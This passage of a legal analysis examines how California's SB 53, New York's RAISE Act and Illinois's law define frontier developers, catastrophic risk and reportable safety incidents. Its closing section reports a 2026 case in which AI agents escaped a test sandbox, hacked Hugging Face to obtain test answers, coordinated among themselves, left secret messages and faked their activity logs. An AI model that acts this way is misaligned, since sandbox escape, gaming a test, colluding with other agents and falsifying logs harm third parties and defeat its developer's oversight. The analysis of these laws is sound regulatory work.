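The March 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's two tiers. Governor Hochul had objected to the original Act in more general terms, writing in a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes that it would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the new test as narrowing the group of large developers. The test does exclude laboratories that spend heavily and earn little, but it also adds high-revenue companies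 that spend less on training. A company with billions in revenue can now be a large frontier developer after an $80 million training run, which was too small to qualify under the original Act.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for basing regulation on the developer. They propose that a frontier AI law should apply to certain kinds of company, and that the law's duties should cover a company's risky activities as a whole. They argue in part that training compute is becoming a poor guide to capability. The rest of their argument would hold even if compute were a perfect guide, because some of the danger doesn't come from any one model.

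In their examples, a developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages safety-critical systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch such failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A company might have a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous non-public data on biological threats, and a much weaker model that has that data. A law that requires assessing only the capable model would miss this combined risk.

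Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI service with hundreds of millions of users is more like a bank than a drug, since attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it and its safety depends on continuous monitoring. Regulators approve a drug as a product because developing one takes years, and once a pill has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous. Much financial regulation applies to the institution, because a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

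A company-based law also requires fewer decisions about where one model ends and the next begins. Developers fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, so someone must decide which changes create a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it finds in its systems, and report major decisions in between. SB 53 partly follows this approach by requiring a large developer to send the state summaries of its risk assessments on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. But its public reports still depend on whether it has released a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and the developer explains in its own framework how it decides that.

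The state laws therefore combine several criteria. They cover a developer because of its model, set its tier by its size, and impose some duties on the organization itself, such as internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such combinations a sensible intermediate step. But the frameworks the states require are still tied to frontier models. For instance, they must cover the security of unreleased model weights, but the required contents don't include protecting a training method from theft, the risk in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example.

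### Revenue as a measure of danger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test uses spending, while the states use revenue. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They present the $1 billion figure as an illustration. Much of the criticism of company-size tests applies better to revenue than to AI spending.

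The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the legislature that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They argued that small companies could also build risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Their letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, drew on the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened after his veto. That group had warned that tests based on a developer's general properties "may inadvertently ignore key players" and might also cover huge companies from other industries that were only exploring AI.

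The letter overstated what the bill left out, since frontier developers with revenue below $500 million do have duties. DeepSeek is also a doubtful example. If its models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, they fall outside the law because of the compute threshold, and removing the revenue test would not change that. The compute threshold also removes much of the worry about other industries, because a supermarket chain that is only trying out AI will not have trained a frontier model.

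Defenders of the revenue threshold can say that it is meant to assign paperwork to companies that can afford it, not to measure danger. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote to the legislature that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens. This is a reasonable defence of lighter duties for most small companies. It is much less convincing for a small company that has already trained a frontier model, because a company that can pay for that much compute can also pay a few people to write a safety framework. A training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would cost about $207 million, based on Jack Clark's 2024 estimate of $69 million for 10^26.

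The lighter tier also leaves out the information most relevant to catastrophe. A frontier developer with little revenue need not assess whether its model could help someone make a weapon, even if the model is the most capable in the world. Revenue is easier to measure than spending because companies already calculate it and nobody has to decide which salaries count as AI research. It may also give some indication of how many people rely on a company's systems. But neither advantage justifies leaving the best-funded laboratories in the lighter tier because they have little revenue.

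A company could try to avoid any size test by splitting into smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, including the common-control tests in banking law. SB 53's affiliate rule is one such test. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be easy to notice, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

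They have a weaker answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to many smaller developers. They argue that a law for the largest companies would still be necessary then, because the most advanced systems would pose distinctive risks, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone behind the frontier. They think heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure is justified, but that strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work.

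A bill in Congress now combines the two financial measures. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill uses the same 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. A large frontier developer would need gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending, counted with affiliates over the preceding 36 months. For a further tier of very large developers, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

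### Hard cases

Three hypothetical companies show how the choice of size test can affect which developers a law covers. The first is a laboratory that has spent $3 billion of its investors' money on AI over three years, including $1.5 billion last year. It trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations at a compute cost of $300 million, and its revenue over the three years was $20 million. The second is a conglomerate with $40 billion in yearly revenue. Its small AI unit has spent $200 million over three years, including $80 million on compute to train one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The third is a software company with $2 billion in yearly revenue that has spent $5 million fine-tuning another developer's open-weight frontier model (one whose weights anyone can download).

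| Company | State laws now | Original RAISE Act | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with little revenue | Frontier developer, not large | Large developer | Covered | Not large, because its revenue is too low |
| Conglomerate with a small AI unit | Large frontier developer | Not a large developer | Not covered | Not large, because its AI spending is too low |
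| Fine-tuner | Probably not a frontier developer | Not a large developer | Not covered | Not large, because its AI spending is too low |

The state laws put the conglomerate in the higher tier and the laboratory in the lower one, although the laboratory used more than three times as much compute and spent fifteen times as much on AI. Both spending-based tests reverse that order. The federal bill would require the laboratory to earn more before its spending counted. The conglomerate could move its AI unit to the lower tier by selling enough of the unit to give up control, provided the buyer's revenue didn't put the unit back above the revenue threshold.

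The fine-tuner is not covered in any column of the table. Under the state laws, this is because it has used too little compute of its own, whether or not the modified model counts as a frontier model. Cooley nevertheless advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. The advice matters most to companies that have trained a frontier model of their own. They are already frontier developers, so if they modify and release someone else's frontier model, it arguably becomes one of theirs and needs a transparency report. A company that has never trained a frontier model could make the same changes and have no obligations under the law.

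The original developer may keep some responsibility for a model after another company modifies it. The trade associations asked California to state that a developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified its model, but the enacted definitions contain no such rule. Under those definitions, to "deploy" a model includes making it available for modification, so a large developer that publishes its weights has reason to include what others could turn the model into in its risk assessment. The developer's duty to report an incident involving a copy modified by someone else depends on whether that copy is still one of "its frontier models", which is unclear from the text.

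Cooley notes that California's SB 53 has no academic exemption. A university that trained a frontier model in California could even be a large frontier developer, because the definition's revenue test does not exclude tuition or hospital income. New York's amendment exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. The wording of that exemption does not cover a Massachusetts university whose model is used in New York. A New York university that sold access to its model might also lose the exemption for that activity, because the exemption covers universities only for academic research.

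New York's law can apply to a foreign developer that has no office in the state. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, and revenue earned abroad counts towards the $500 million threshold. If a company in Paris publishes a model's weights and somebody runs them on a server in Albany, the model is operating partly in New York, even if the company has no customers there. SB 53 contains no express territorial limit, but Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. A foreign company would have trouble relying on that presumption if it offers its model to Californians, but it would have a better case if its only link to the state is that someone there downloaded the model.

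California and New York would both struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States. But New York prohibits a large frontier developer from deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed an ownership disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This gives a foreign company with paying customers in New York a reason to identify itself, though it gives little reason to a company that publishes its model weights for free.

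## Defining catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois all define catastrophic risk in the same words. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and it must arise from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

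- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

A risk has to meet every part of the definition. If a terrorist used a frontier model to plan a bombing with ordinary explosives, more than 50 people might die, but the model would not have done any of the things the definition lists.

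### How likely the disaster must be

The California Legislature required the risk to be "foreseeable and material" without defining either word, and the other two states did not define them either. "Foreseeable" presumably refers to what a reasonable developer could anticipate. "Material" is harder to apply because the text sets no minimum probability and no period over which to measure it.

The definition doesn't specify whether a higher potential death toll can make a small probability material. Suppose a developer estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone carry out a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. The developer could call this risk immaterial because the attack almost certainly won't happen in any given year. It could also call the risk material because such an attack might kill a million people, and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a million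 deaths is an average of 1,000 deaths a year.

The period also matters, because the same yearly chance adds up to about 1 percent over ten years. If thirty models each posed this risk independently, the chance of at least one attack in a single year would be about 3 percent. But the definition covers one developer's activities with one model, so no company has to add up the risk from all the models.

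It is also unclear whether a developer should measure the risk before or after applying its safeguards. For example, a model might be able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen, but a filter might block nearly all such requests. The rules on safety frameworks suggest starting with the unprotected model, because developers choose mitigations based on the results of assessing whether its capabilities "could pose" a catastrophic risk. The word "could" also makes it harder for a company to skip the assessment by deciding at the outset that the risk is immaterial.

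The missing threshold is a bigger problem for the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company could privately treat any chance below 1 percent as immaterial and announce that its model poses no catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a 1 percent cut-off is hard to call unreasonable when the legislature set no threshold.

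Business groups also objected to the whistleblower rules, which protect reports of a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. In a letter reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the terms inherently subjective and asked for a bright line.

With a numerical threshold, companies and officials might argue about the estimate instead of the statute's wording, because nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack well enough to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 5,000. Even without a number, the legislature could have specified the period over which to measure the risk, or stated whether safeguards count.

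### The developer's contribution

The definition covers disasters that a developer would materially contribute to by developing, storing, using or deploying its model, even if the developer doesn't cause them. Storage could contribute if a thief copied the weights from a poorly protected server and used the model to make a weapon. Use includes the company's own work with a model it has never released.

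In all three states, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate it. Illinois also excludes access for research. The Illinois addition makes little difference to what counts as a catastrophic risk, because a risk from such access could still arise from the developer's development or storage of the model.

The text does not specify how large a material contribution must be. Suppose a group trying to make a nerve agent gets most of its knowledge from a trained chemist and uses a model to solve one difficult step. The model's contribution is clearly material if the chemist would never have solved that step, but this is less clear if the model only saved two weeks. SB 1047 used a slightly different test, defining critical harms as those a model had "caused or materially enabled". "Enabled" suggests that the harm might not have happened without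 the model, whereas a model can contribute to harm that would have happened anyway.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for a harm. This doesn't change the definition, because a developer can materially contribute to an attack for which a terrorist is responsible. The clause will probably matter most in lawsuits under other laws, since New York penalizes developers for failures such as not reporting an incident, rather than for the harm itself.

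### Fifty people or a billion dollars

An incident crosses the casualty threshold at 51 people. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Fifty-one serious injuries would also qualify even if nobody died, though summaries sometimes mention only deaths, as the committee's September analysis does in its opening pages. The laws do not define serious injury. They also do not combine casualties with property damage, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold.

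Property may be tangible or intangible, so the term should cover data and trade secrets as well as buildings. It is less clear whether lost business counts. A cyberattack that closed a port for two weeks might destroy $200 million worth of equipment and data and cost companies another $3 billion in lost trade. A developer could argue that the $3 billion was lost income, not damage to property.

Intangible property would ordinarily include shares, and an attack might reduce a company's market value by $5 billion while doing far less damage to its equipment and data. California and New York exclude such losses by providing that the loss of value of equity is not damage to or loss of property. California's rule is easy to miss because it is in a separate section at the end of the chapter (Section 22757.16) rather than in the definition of catastrophic risk. The whistleblower chapter repeats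 it. New York's version is in Section 1423. Illinois's definitions of catastrophic risk and property do not mention equity, so a fall in share prices could arguably count there unless another section of the Act excludes it.

The committee's September analysis lists the equity rule among the exclusions from catastrophic risk, as though it were part of the definition. Elsewhere, the analysis describes an exemption for "risks that would result in loss of the value of equity". That description is too broad, because if a cyberattack killed 60 people and also wiped out a company's market value, the deaths would still count.

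The numbers changed several times before the states settled on the present ones. The table's figures for the original RAISE Act come from the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, a plain-language overview of the bill.

| Text | Term | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and crimes |
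| Original RAISE Act, June 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53 draft, July 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| Present text in all three states | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

SB 1047's provision on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required mass casualties. A radiological bomb that made a city district unusable but killed nobody could qualify only under a catch-all clause for other grave harms of comparable severity. The present text has no catch-all clause, but it covers such a bomb directly if the damage exceeds $1 billion.

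The legislative record contains little explanation of why lawmakers chose these figures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave one general reason in its July analysis of SB 53, that the high threshold meant "only the most dire situations are captured". This explains why the numbers are large but would support 200 people as well as 100. The September analysis reports the new figure of 50 without giving a reason. Its list of amendments that narrowed the bill omits the change, perhaps because halving the casualty figure broadened it. Neither SB 53's findings nor New York's discuss the numbers.

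A law that covers only the worst disasters needs a threshold, and any exact figure would have been somewhat arbitrary. But without a stated reason for the figure, later lawmakers have little to help them decide whether to change it. Under SB 1047, the state would have adjusted the dollar figure for inflation every year, but the present laws contain no such rule. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $740 million in today's money, so the property threshold will slowly become easier to reach.

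### A single incident

The harm from a single incident can spread over a long time. If someone releases a pathogen and it kills thousands of people over the following year, all the deaths arise from one release. It is harder to decide whether a series of separate acts counts as one incident.

Suppose a model acting on its own defrauds 20,000 people of $60,000 each over six months, for a total of $1.2 billion. The July draft of SB 53 covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have included this fraud. The enacted text keeps only "single incident". A developer could therefore argue that there were 20,000 incidents, none of them close to $1 billion. The Attorney General could answer that one campaign by one model is one incident, since the law doesn't define "incident". The change helps the developer, because the legislature removed the terms that described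 the fraud. SB 53's instruction that courts construe it liberally to carry out its purposes helps the Attorney General. New York's law has no such instruction.

SB 1047 addressed this problem only for cyberattacks, by covering a "series" of them. Under the current text, ten linked attacks that each cause $150 million in damage might not qualify. Harm that builds up through millions of unrelated conversations almost certainly doesn't qualify, however large the total.

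### What the model must do

The list of conduct changed more than the numbers did. This table compares the two earlier California texts with the one all three states now use.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 draft, July 2025 | Present text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one |
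| Cyberattacks | Carrying out attacks on critical infrastructure, or giving precise instructions for them | Carrying out or assisting any cyberattack | Carrying out any cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes | Any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
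| Loss of control | Not listed separately | Evading the control of developer or user | Evading the control of developer or user |
| Other harms | Any of comparable severity | None | None |

"Expert-level" help could mean at least two things. The help could be as good as a specialist's, or it could let a beginner do what only a specialist could do before. A model that helps a professor with one very hard step might meet only the first test, while one that takes a beginner through steps any graduate student knows arguably meets only the second.

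The committee's July analysis emphasizes what a model enables its user to do. Its staff wrote that each capability on the list would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. They contrasted a search engine, which might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that could guide the person through making a new one. This comparison follows the advice of Governor Newsom's expert group to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what earlier technology already made possible. The expertise argument explains fairly well why the list includes weapons and cyberattacks, but it poorly explains the inclusion of theft and assault, which people have always committed without expertise. The staff's other argument, that a model needing little or no human prompting can commit these crimes in ways that earlier technology could not, is a better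 explanation for including them.

The most important narrowing probably concerns cyberattacks. Suppose a criminal gang directs a frontier model step by step through an attack on a power grid, and 200 people die. SB 1047 would have covered the attack if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions, and the July draft covered assistance of any kind. The cyberattack provision in the present text does not cover the attack, because the gang supervised the model. The gang may have tricked the model into ignoring the developer's rules, but it would be a stretch to say the model evaded the developer's control.

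The law's condition about human oversight does not apply to weapons. If the same gang used the model's expert-level help to make a nerve agent, its close supervision of the model would be irrelevant. The California committee's analyses do not explain why human-directed misuse should count for a chemical weapon but not for an attack on a power grid.

The definition's scope also depends on what counts as "meaningful" oversight. A person might start an attack with one instruction and look at the results the next morning. The earlier texts required only that oversight or intervention be limited, which is clearly true in this case. Under the present wording, a developer could argue that the morning check is meaningful oversight, though it doesn't seem meaningful if the person can't follow or stop what the model is doing.

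The list of crimes also leaves gaps. Classifying a model's conduct as murder requires imagining a human doing the same thing, but whether a human committed murder normally depends on their state of mind, and the law doesn't specify what state of mind to imagine. If an AI agent running a chemical plant carelessly released toxic gas and killed 60 people, the human equivalent would more likely be manslaughter, which is not on the list. Arson isn't listed either. SB 1047's broader wording included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence.

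The chemical plant case could still fall under the provision on evading control, for example if the agent ignored an order to shut down. That provision does not require a crime or a weapon, and it can apply when a model escapes its user's control even if the developer can still switch it off. But the law does not define "evading". A model that hides a copy of itself on another server plainly evades control, but one that keeps running because of a faulty stop button may only have malfunctioned.

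### The exclusions

The definition excludes three sources of risk. One is information that a frontier model outputs, if that information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. To apply this exclusion, a developer has to work out what a person could have found without using a foundation model.

Suppose a model combines instructions from forty scientific papers into one procedure, corrects an error in one of the papers and warns the user which step usually fails. Even if every underlying fact is public, the finished procedure probably isn't public in a substantially similar form, so the exclusion should not apply. The exclusion should apply if the model merely repeats a procedure from one freely available paper.

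Many cases will lie between these two. To measure how much a model helps, a developer could give one group of volunteers only the internet and another group both the internet and the model, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless substitute task. The amount of help is what matters for public safety. But the exclusion depends on the form in which information is available, so a developer might try to rely on it even where the model made a large difference to what people could do.

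The version in SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. The present wording drops the reference to an ordinary person, which might let a developer rely on an obscure specialist archive that the public can technically use. But it is stricter about AI models. Under SB 1047, a model below the compute threshold could count as a public source, but now no foundation model can. It remains unclear whether a model's answer counts as public information once someone posts it on a website, since the website is not a foundation model but the information came from one.

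This exclusion covers only information. It does not apply when a model carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if the attack code was already public, because the risk comes from what the model did.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the US military lawfully uses a frontier model in a cyber operation, the risk from that operation doesn't count as catastrophic risk. The exclusion doesn't cover state or foreign governments. Its application to accidents is less clear. If a model escaped the military's control during an otherwise lawful operation, one could attribute the risk to either the operation or the model.

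The remaining exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It seems to add little, because the main definition already requires the developer's activities to have materially contributed. In practice, it may reassure developers that they aren't responsible for every program that includes their model.

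### Critical safety incidents

A catastrophic risk is a possible future disaster, while a critical safety incident has already happened. Most kinds of reportable incident can involve far fewer than 50 casualties.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Harm needed now | July 2025 draft of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
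| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Some harm, with no number stated | The same |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | No harm needed, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | No harm and no increased risk needed |

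One injured person is therefore enough if the injury results from stolen weights or a loss of control. The injury need not be serious, because the term here is "bodily injury" rather than the "serious injury" used in the definition of catastrophic risk.

The rule on reporting catastrophic risks that materialize is ambiguous. Suppose a model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, but the attackers release it badly and 12 people die. On one reading, the developer must report this because the danger came true and caused harm. On another, a catastrophic risk materializes only when more than 50 people die or are seriously injured. The first reading fits the words better, since the provision covers "harm" without giving a number. It also makes more sense for a reporting system, because officials would want to know about a chemical attack that would have killed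 far more people if the attackers had released the agent properly.

The rule on deception is the only one that requires no harm. It applies only when a model deceives the developer, not a customer, and it exempts deception during a test designed to elicit it. The exemption does not cover a model that tampers with its monitoring during an ordinary programming test, because nobody designed that test to provoke deception. But the developer must still decide whether the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The word "material" is again undefined, and the developer must choose what to compare the risk with.

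Amendments to SB 53 after July removed many of the early warnings that the state would otherwise have received. According to the committee's September analysis, the amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that result in harm. SB 1047 had also covered incidents that had not yet hurt anyone. It defined an AI safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example through the theft of model weights or a critical failure of technical controls.

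The change limits the reporting of stolen model weights. If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer need not report the theft as a critical safety incident under SB 53's main chapter. The thieves can keep the copy for years, remove its safeguards and use it at any time. By the time an injury makes the theft reportable, the state will have lost its chance to prepare.

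SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition, under which the theft may also qualify if it results in damage to or loss of property. That definition mainly determines which employees the chapter protects, and it doesn't require the company to report anything.

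## Which incidents would count as catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of an event that would meet the rest of the definition, so strictly speaking no past event can be one. The event must be a single incident that involves a frontier model and conduct on the statutory list, the developer must materially contribute to the harm, and the harm must exceed one of the two thresholds. Whether the developer must report an event is a separate matter. The conclusions below are readings of the statutory text, and a court could reach different ones.

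### Five imagined cases

The cases in this table are invented. In all but the outage, assume that the model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train.

| Imagined case | Frontier model | Listed conduct | Material contribution | Single incident | Large enough harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner makes and releases a pathogen with a model's expert help, and 70 people die | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
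| An agent acting alone takes $2,000 from each of 600,000 people over five months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Only if the losses add up |
| 60 separate self-harm deaths in a year follow conversations with an assistant | Yes | Almost certainly not | Disputed | No | No, one death each |
| A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations causes an outage costing $1.3 billion | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
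| A person directs every step of a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the pathogen case, a frontier model helps a user create and release a biological weapon. The help is expert-level on any reading, since it lets a beginner do what only a specialist could do before. The developer contributes materially by making the model available, because the user could not have succeeded without it. All 70 deaths come from one release, and that number is above the threshold. If the model had only repeated publicly available information, the developer's best argument would be the exclusion for such information.

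Suppose instead that the developer notices the conversations and the police arrest the user a week before the release. The model gave the same help, but there appears to be no critical safety incident, because nobody has come to harm and the model did not deceive its developer. A developer would presumably call the police while the plot was under way, but on this reading SB 53 wouldn't require it to. The duty to alert an authority within 24 hours applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk.

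The fraud also involves a frontier model, and theft by false pretense without meaningful human supervision is listed conduct. The developer contributed by supplying the model. Whether the campaign is a single incident may depend on how the agent works. There would be a good case for calling it one incident if the agent tricked one payment company into moving money out of 600,000 accounts, but a weaker case if it held 600,000 separate conversations with victims. If the whole campaign counts as one incident, the loss passes $1 billion with the 500,001st victim. Somebody would have to notice that the thefts were connected, which is difficult when the victims use hundreds of different banks.

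The assistant in the third case also runs on a frontier model, but its conduct is not on the list. California ordinarily treats deliberately encouraging a suicide as a separate crime, not as murder. Material contribution would also be hard to prove for many of the deaths, because a death can follow a conversation without resulting from it. Even if the legislature added encouraging suicide to the list, the case would not count as catastrophic, because it consists of 60 incidents with one death each and the definition provides no way to add them together.

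The reporting rules might still cover some of these deaths individually. A developer must report a loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one death, and the law doesn't define loss of control. If an assistant repeatedly failed to follow its developer's instructions to direct people in distress towards help, someone could argue that the developer had lost control of it. That argument seems strained, because the neighbouring provisions concern stolen weights and models that deceive their developers, which suggests that loss of control means something more drastic than an unreliable safeguard. Other laws address these harms more directly. Eight states have sued OpenAI over allegations that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

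In the outage case, a model that runs part of a cloud company's network shuts it down by mistake. The outage would not count because the model is below the compute threshold. With 30 percent more training compute, the model would be a frontier model, at 1.04 × 10^26 operations, but the outage would probably still fall outside the definition. A mistaken shutdown is neither a cyberattack nor one of the listed crimes, and the model did not evade anyone's control unless it resisted attempts to stop it. The outage clearly meets the requirements that the developer contribute to the harm and that the harm come from a single incident. It is unclear whether the harm would be large enough, because most of the cost of an outage is lost business, which may not count as damage to property.

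The directed cyberattack falls outside the definition only because a person supervised it throughout. The developer may be unable to tell whether a person did, because it sees instructions arriving at its servers, and a program can send those as easily as a person can. If the attacker had left a script to approve each step, the developer's records might look the same, but the attack would arguably fall within the definition.

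A developer in that position may have to wait for investigators to work out what the attacker did before it knows whether it has anything to report. Suspicion alone does not start the reporting deadline in California or New York. California's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours will start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to IRMI, an insurance-industry publisher.

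Three of these five cases would not count because the conduct involved isn't on the list. In the best-known incidents of 2026, the models did roughly what the list describes but caused little measurable damage.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on OpenAI models left a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days and that the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside the company's systems. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face reported no effect on other customer-facing material. Mission Local, a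 San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

By these accounts, the intrusion meets most of the definition. OpenAI does not have to publish how much compute it used to train the models, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats them as frontier models. The agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, and they evaded their developer's control. OpenAI was running the test, but its oversight is hard to call meaningful. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own work, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

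OpenAI contributed materially, since it was using the models itself and had switched off safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. Hundreds of agents took part, but they shared one aim and one main target, so the attack looks like a single incident. Only the harm fails to meet the definition, because nobody was physically injured and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

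The intrusion did too little harm to count as a catastrophe, but it could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, depending on what the same models could foreseeably have done to a more fragile target. The attack is good evidence that frontier models can carry out cyberattacks nobody asked for, but weaker evidence of how much damage such attacks would do, because these agents were trying to get test answers and took little else.

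Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident clearly don't apply, because incidents involving model weights or a loss of control must result in death or bodily injury. Arnold and Llerena also rule out a third, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, because they think the harm must be on the catastrophic scale. But the wording also allows a reading in which any harm is enough. Under that reading, the state could argue that testing these models posed a foreseeable and material risk of a billion-dollar attack, and that the intrusion was that risk materializing on a small scale. The state would first have to show that so large a risk existed.

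The remaining provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research nonprofit METR reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs fits the phrase "deceptive techniques" well if OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents.

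The California law's exclusion covers only deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception. Arnold and Llerena also think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion.

They expect the requirement that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk to be harder to meet. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities increase risk to some extent, and that an incident with so little harm falls far short of mass casualties. That is a fair point about the hacking, but the provision concerns what the deception demonstrates, and a developer that cannot trust its own logs is less able to stop an agent before it does something worse. The evidence from August makes the case for calling the intrusion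 a critical safety incident considerably stronger than it looked in July, though it is still open to dispute.

### The official reading

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, one of the office's deputy directors, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

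Neither statement explains how the office applied the rule on deception. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR reported the faked logs. The background paper for his hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits the rule on deception, which is the provision most likely to apply. The office's view also doesn't bind the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties under SB 53.

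The public cannot look up whether any company has filed a report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs developers and members of the public to a confidential portal, and the legislature exempted the reports from California's public records law. Cal OES must produce anonymized annual summaries starting January 1, 2027. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the attack, but it may not have used the portal. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

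A filed report might not contain much. The form asks for the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. Having to give reasons may discourage companies from reporting doubtful cases. To report the faked logs as deception, OpenAI would have had to explain in writing why they demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

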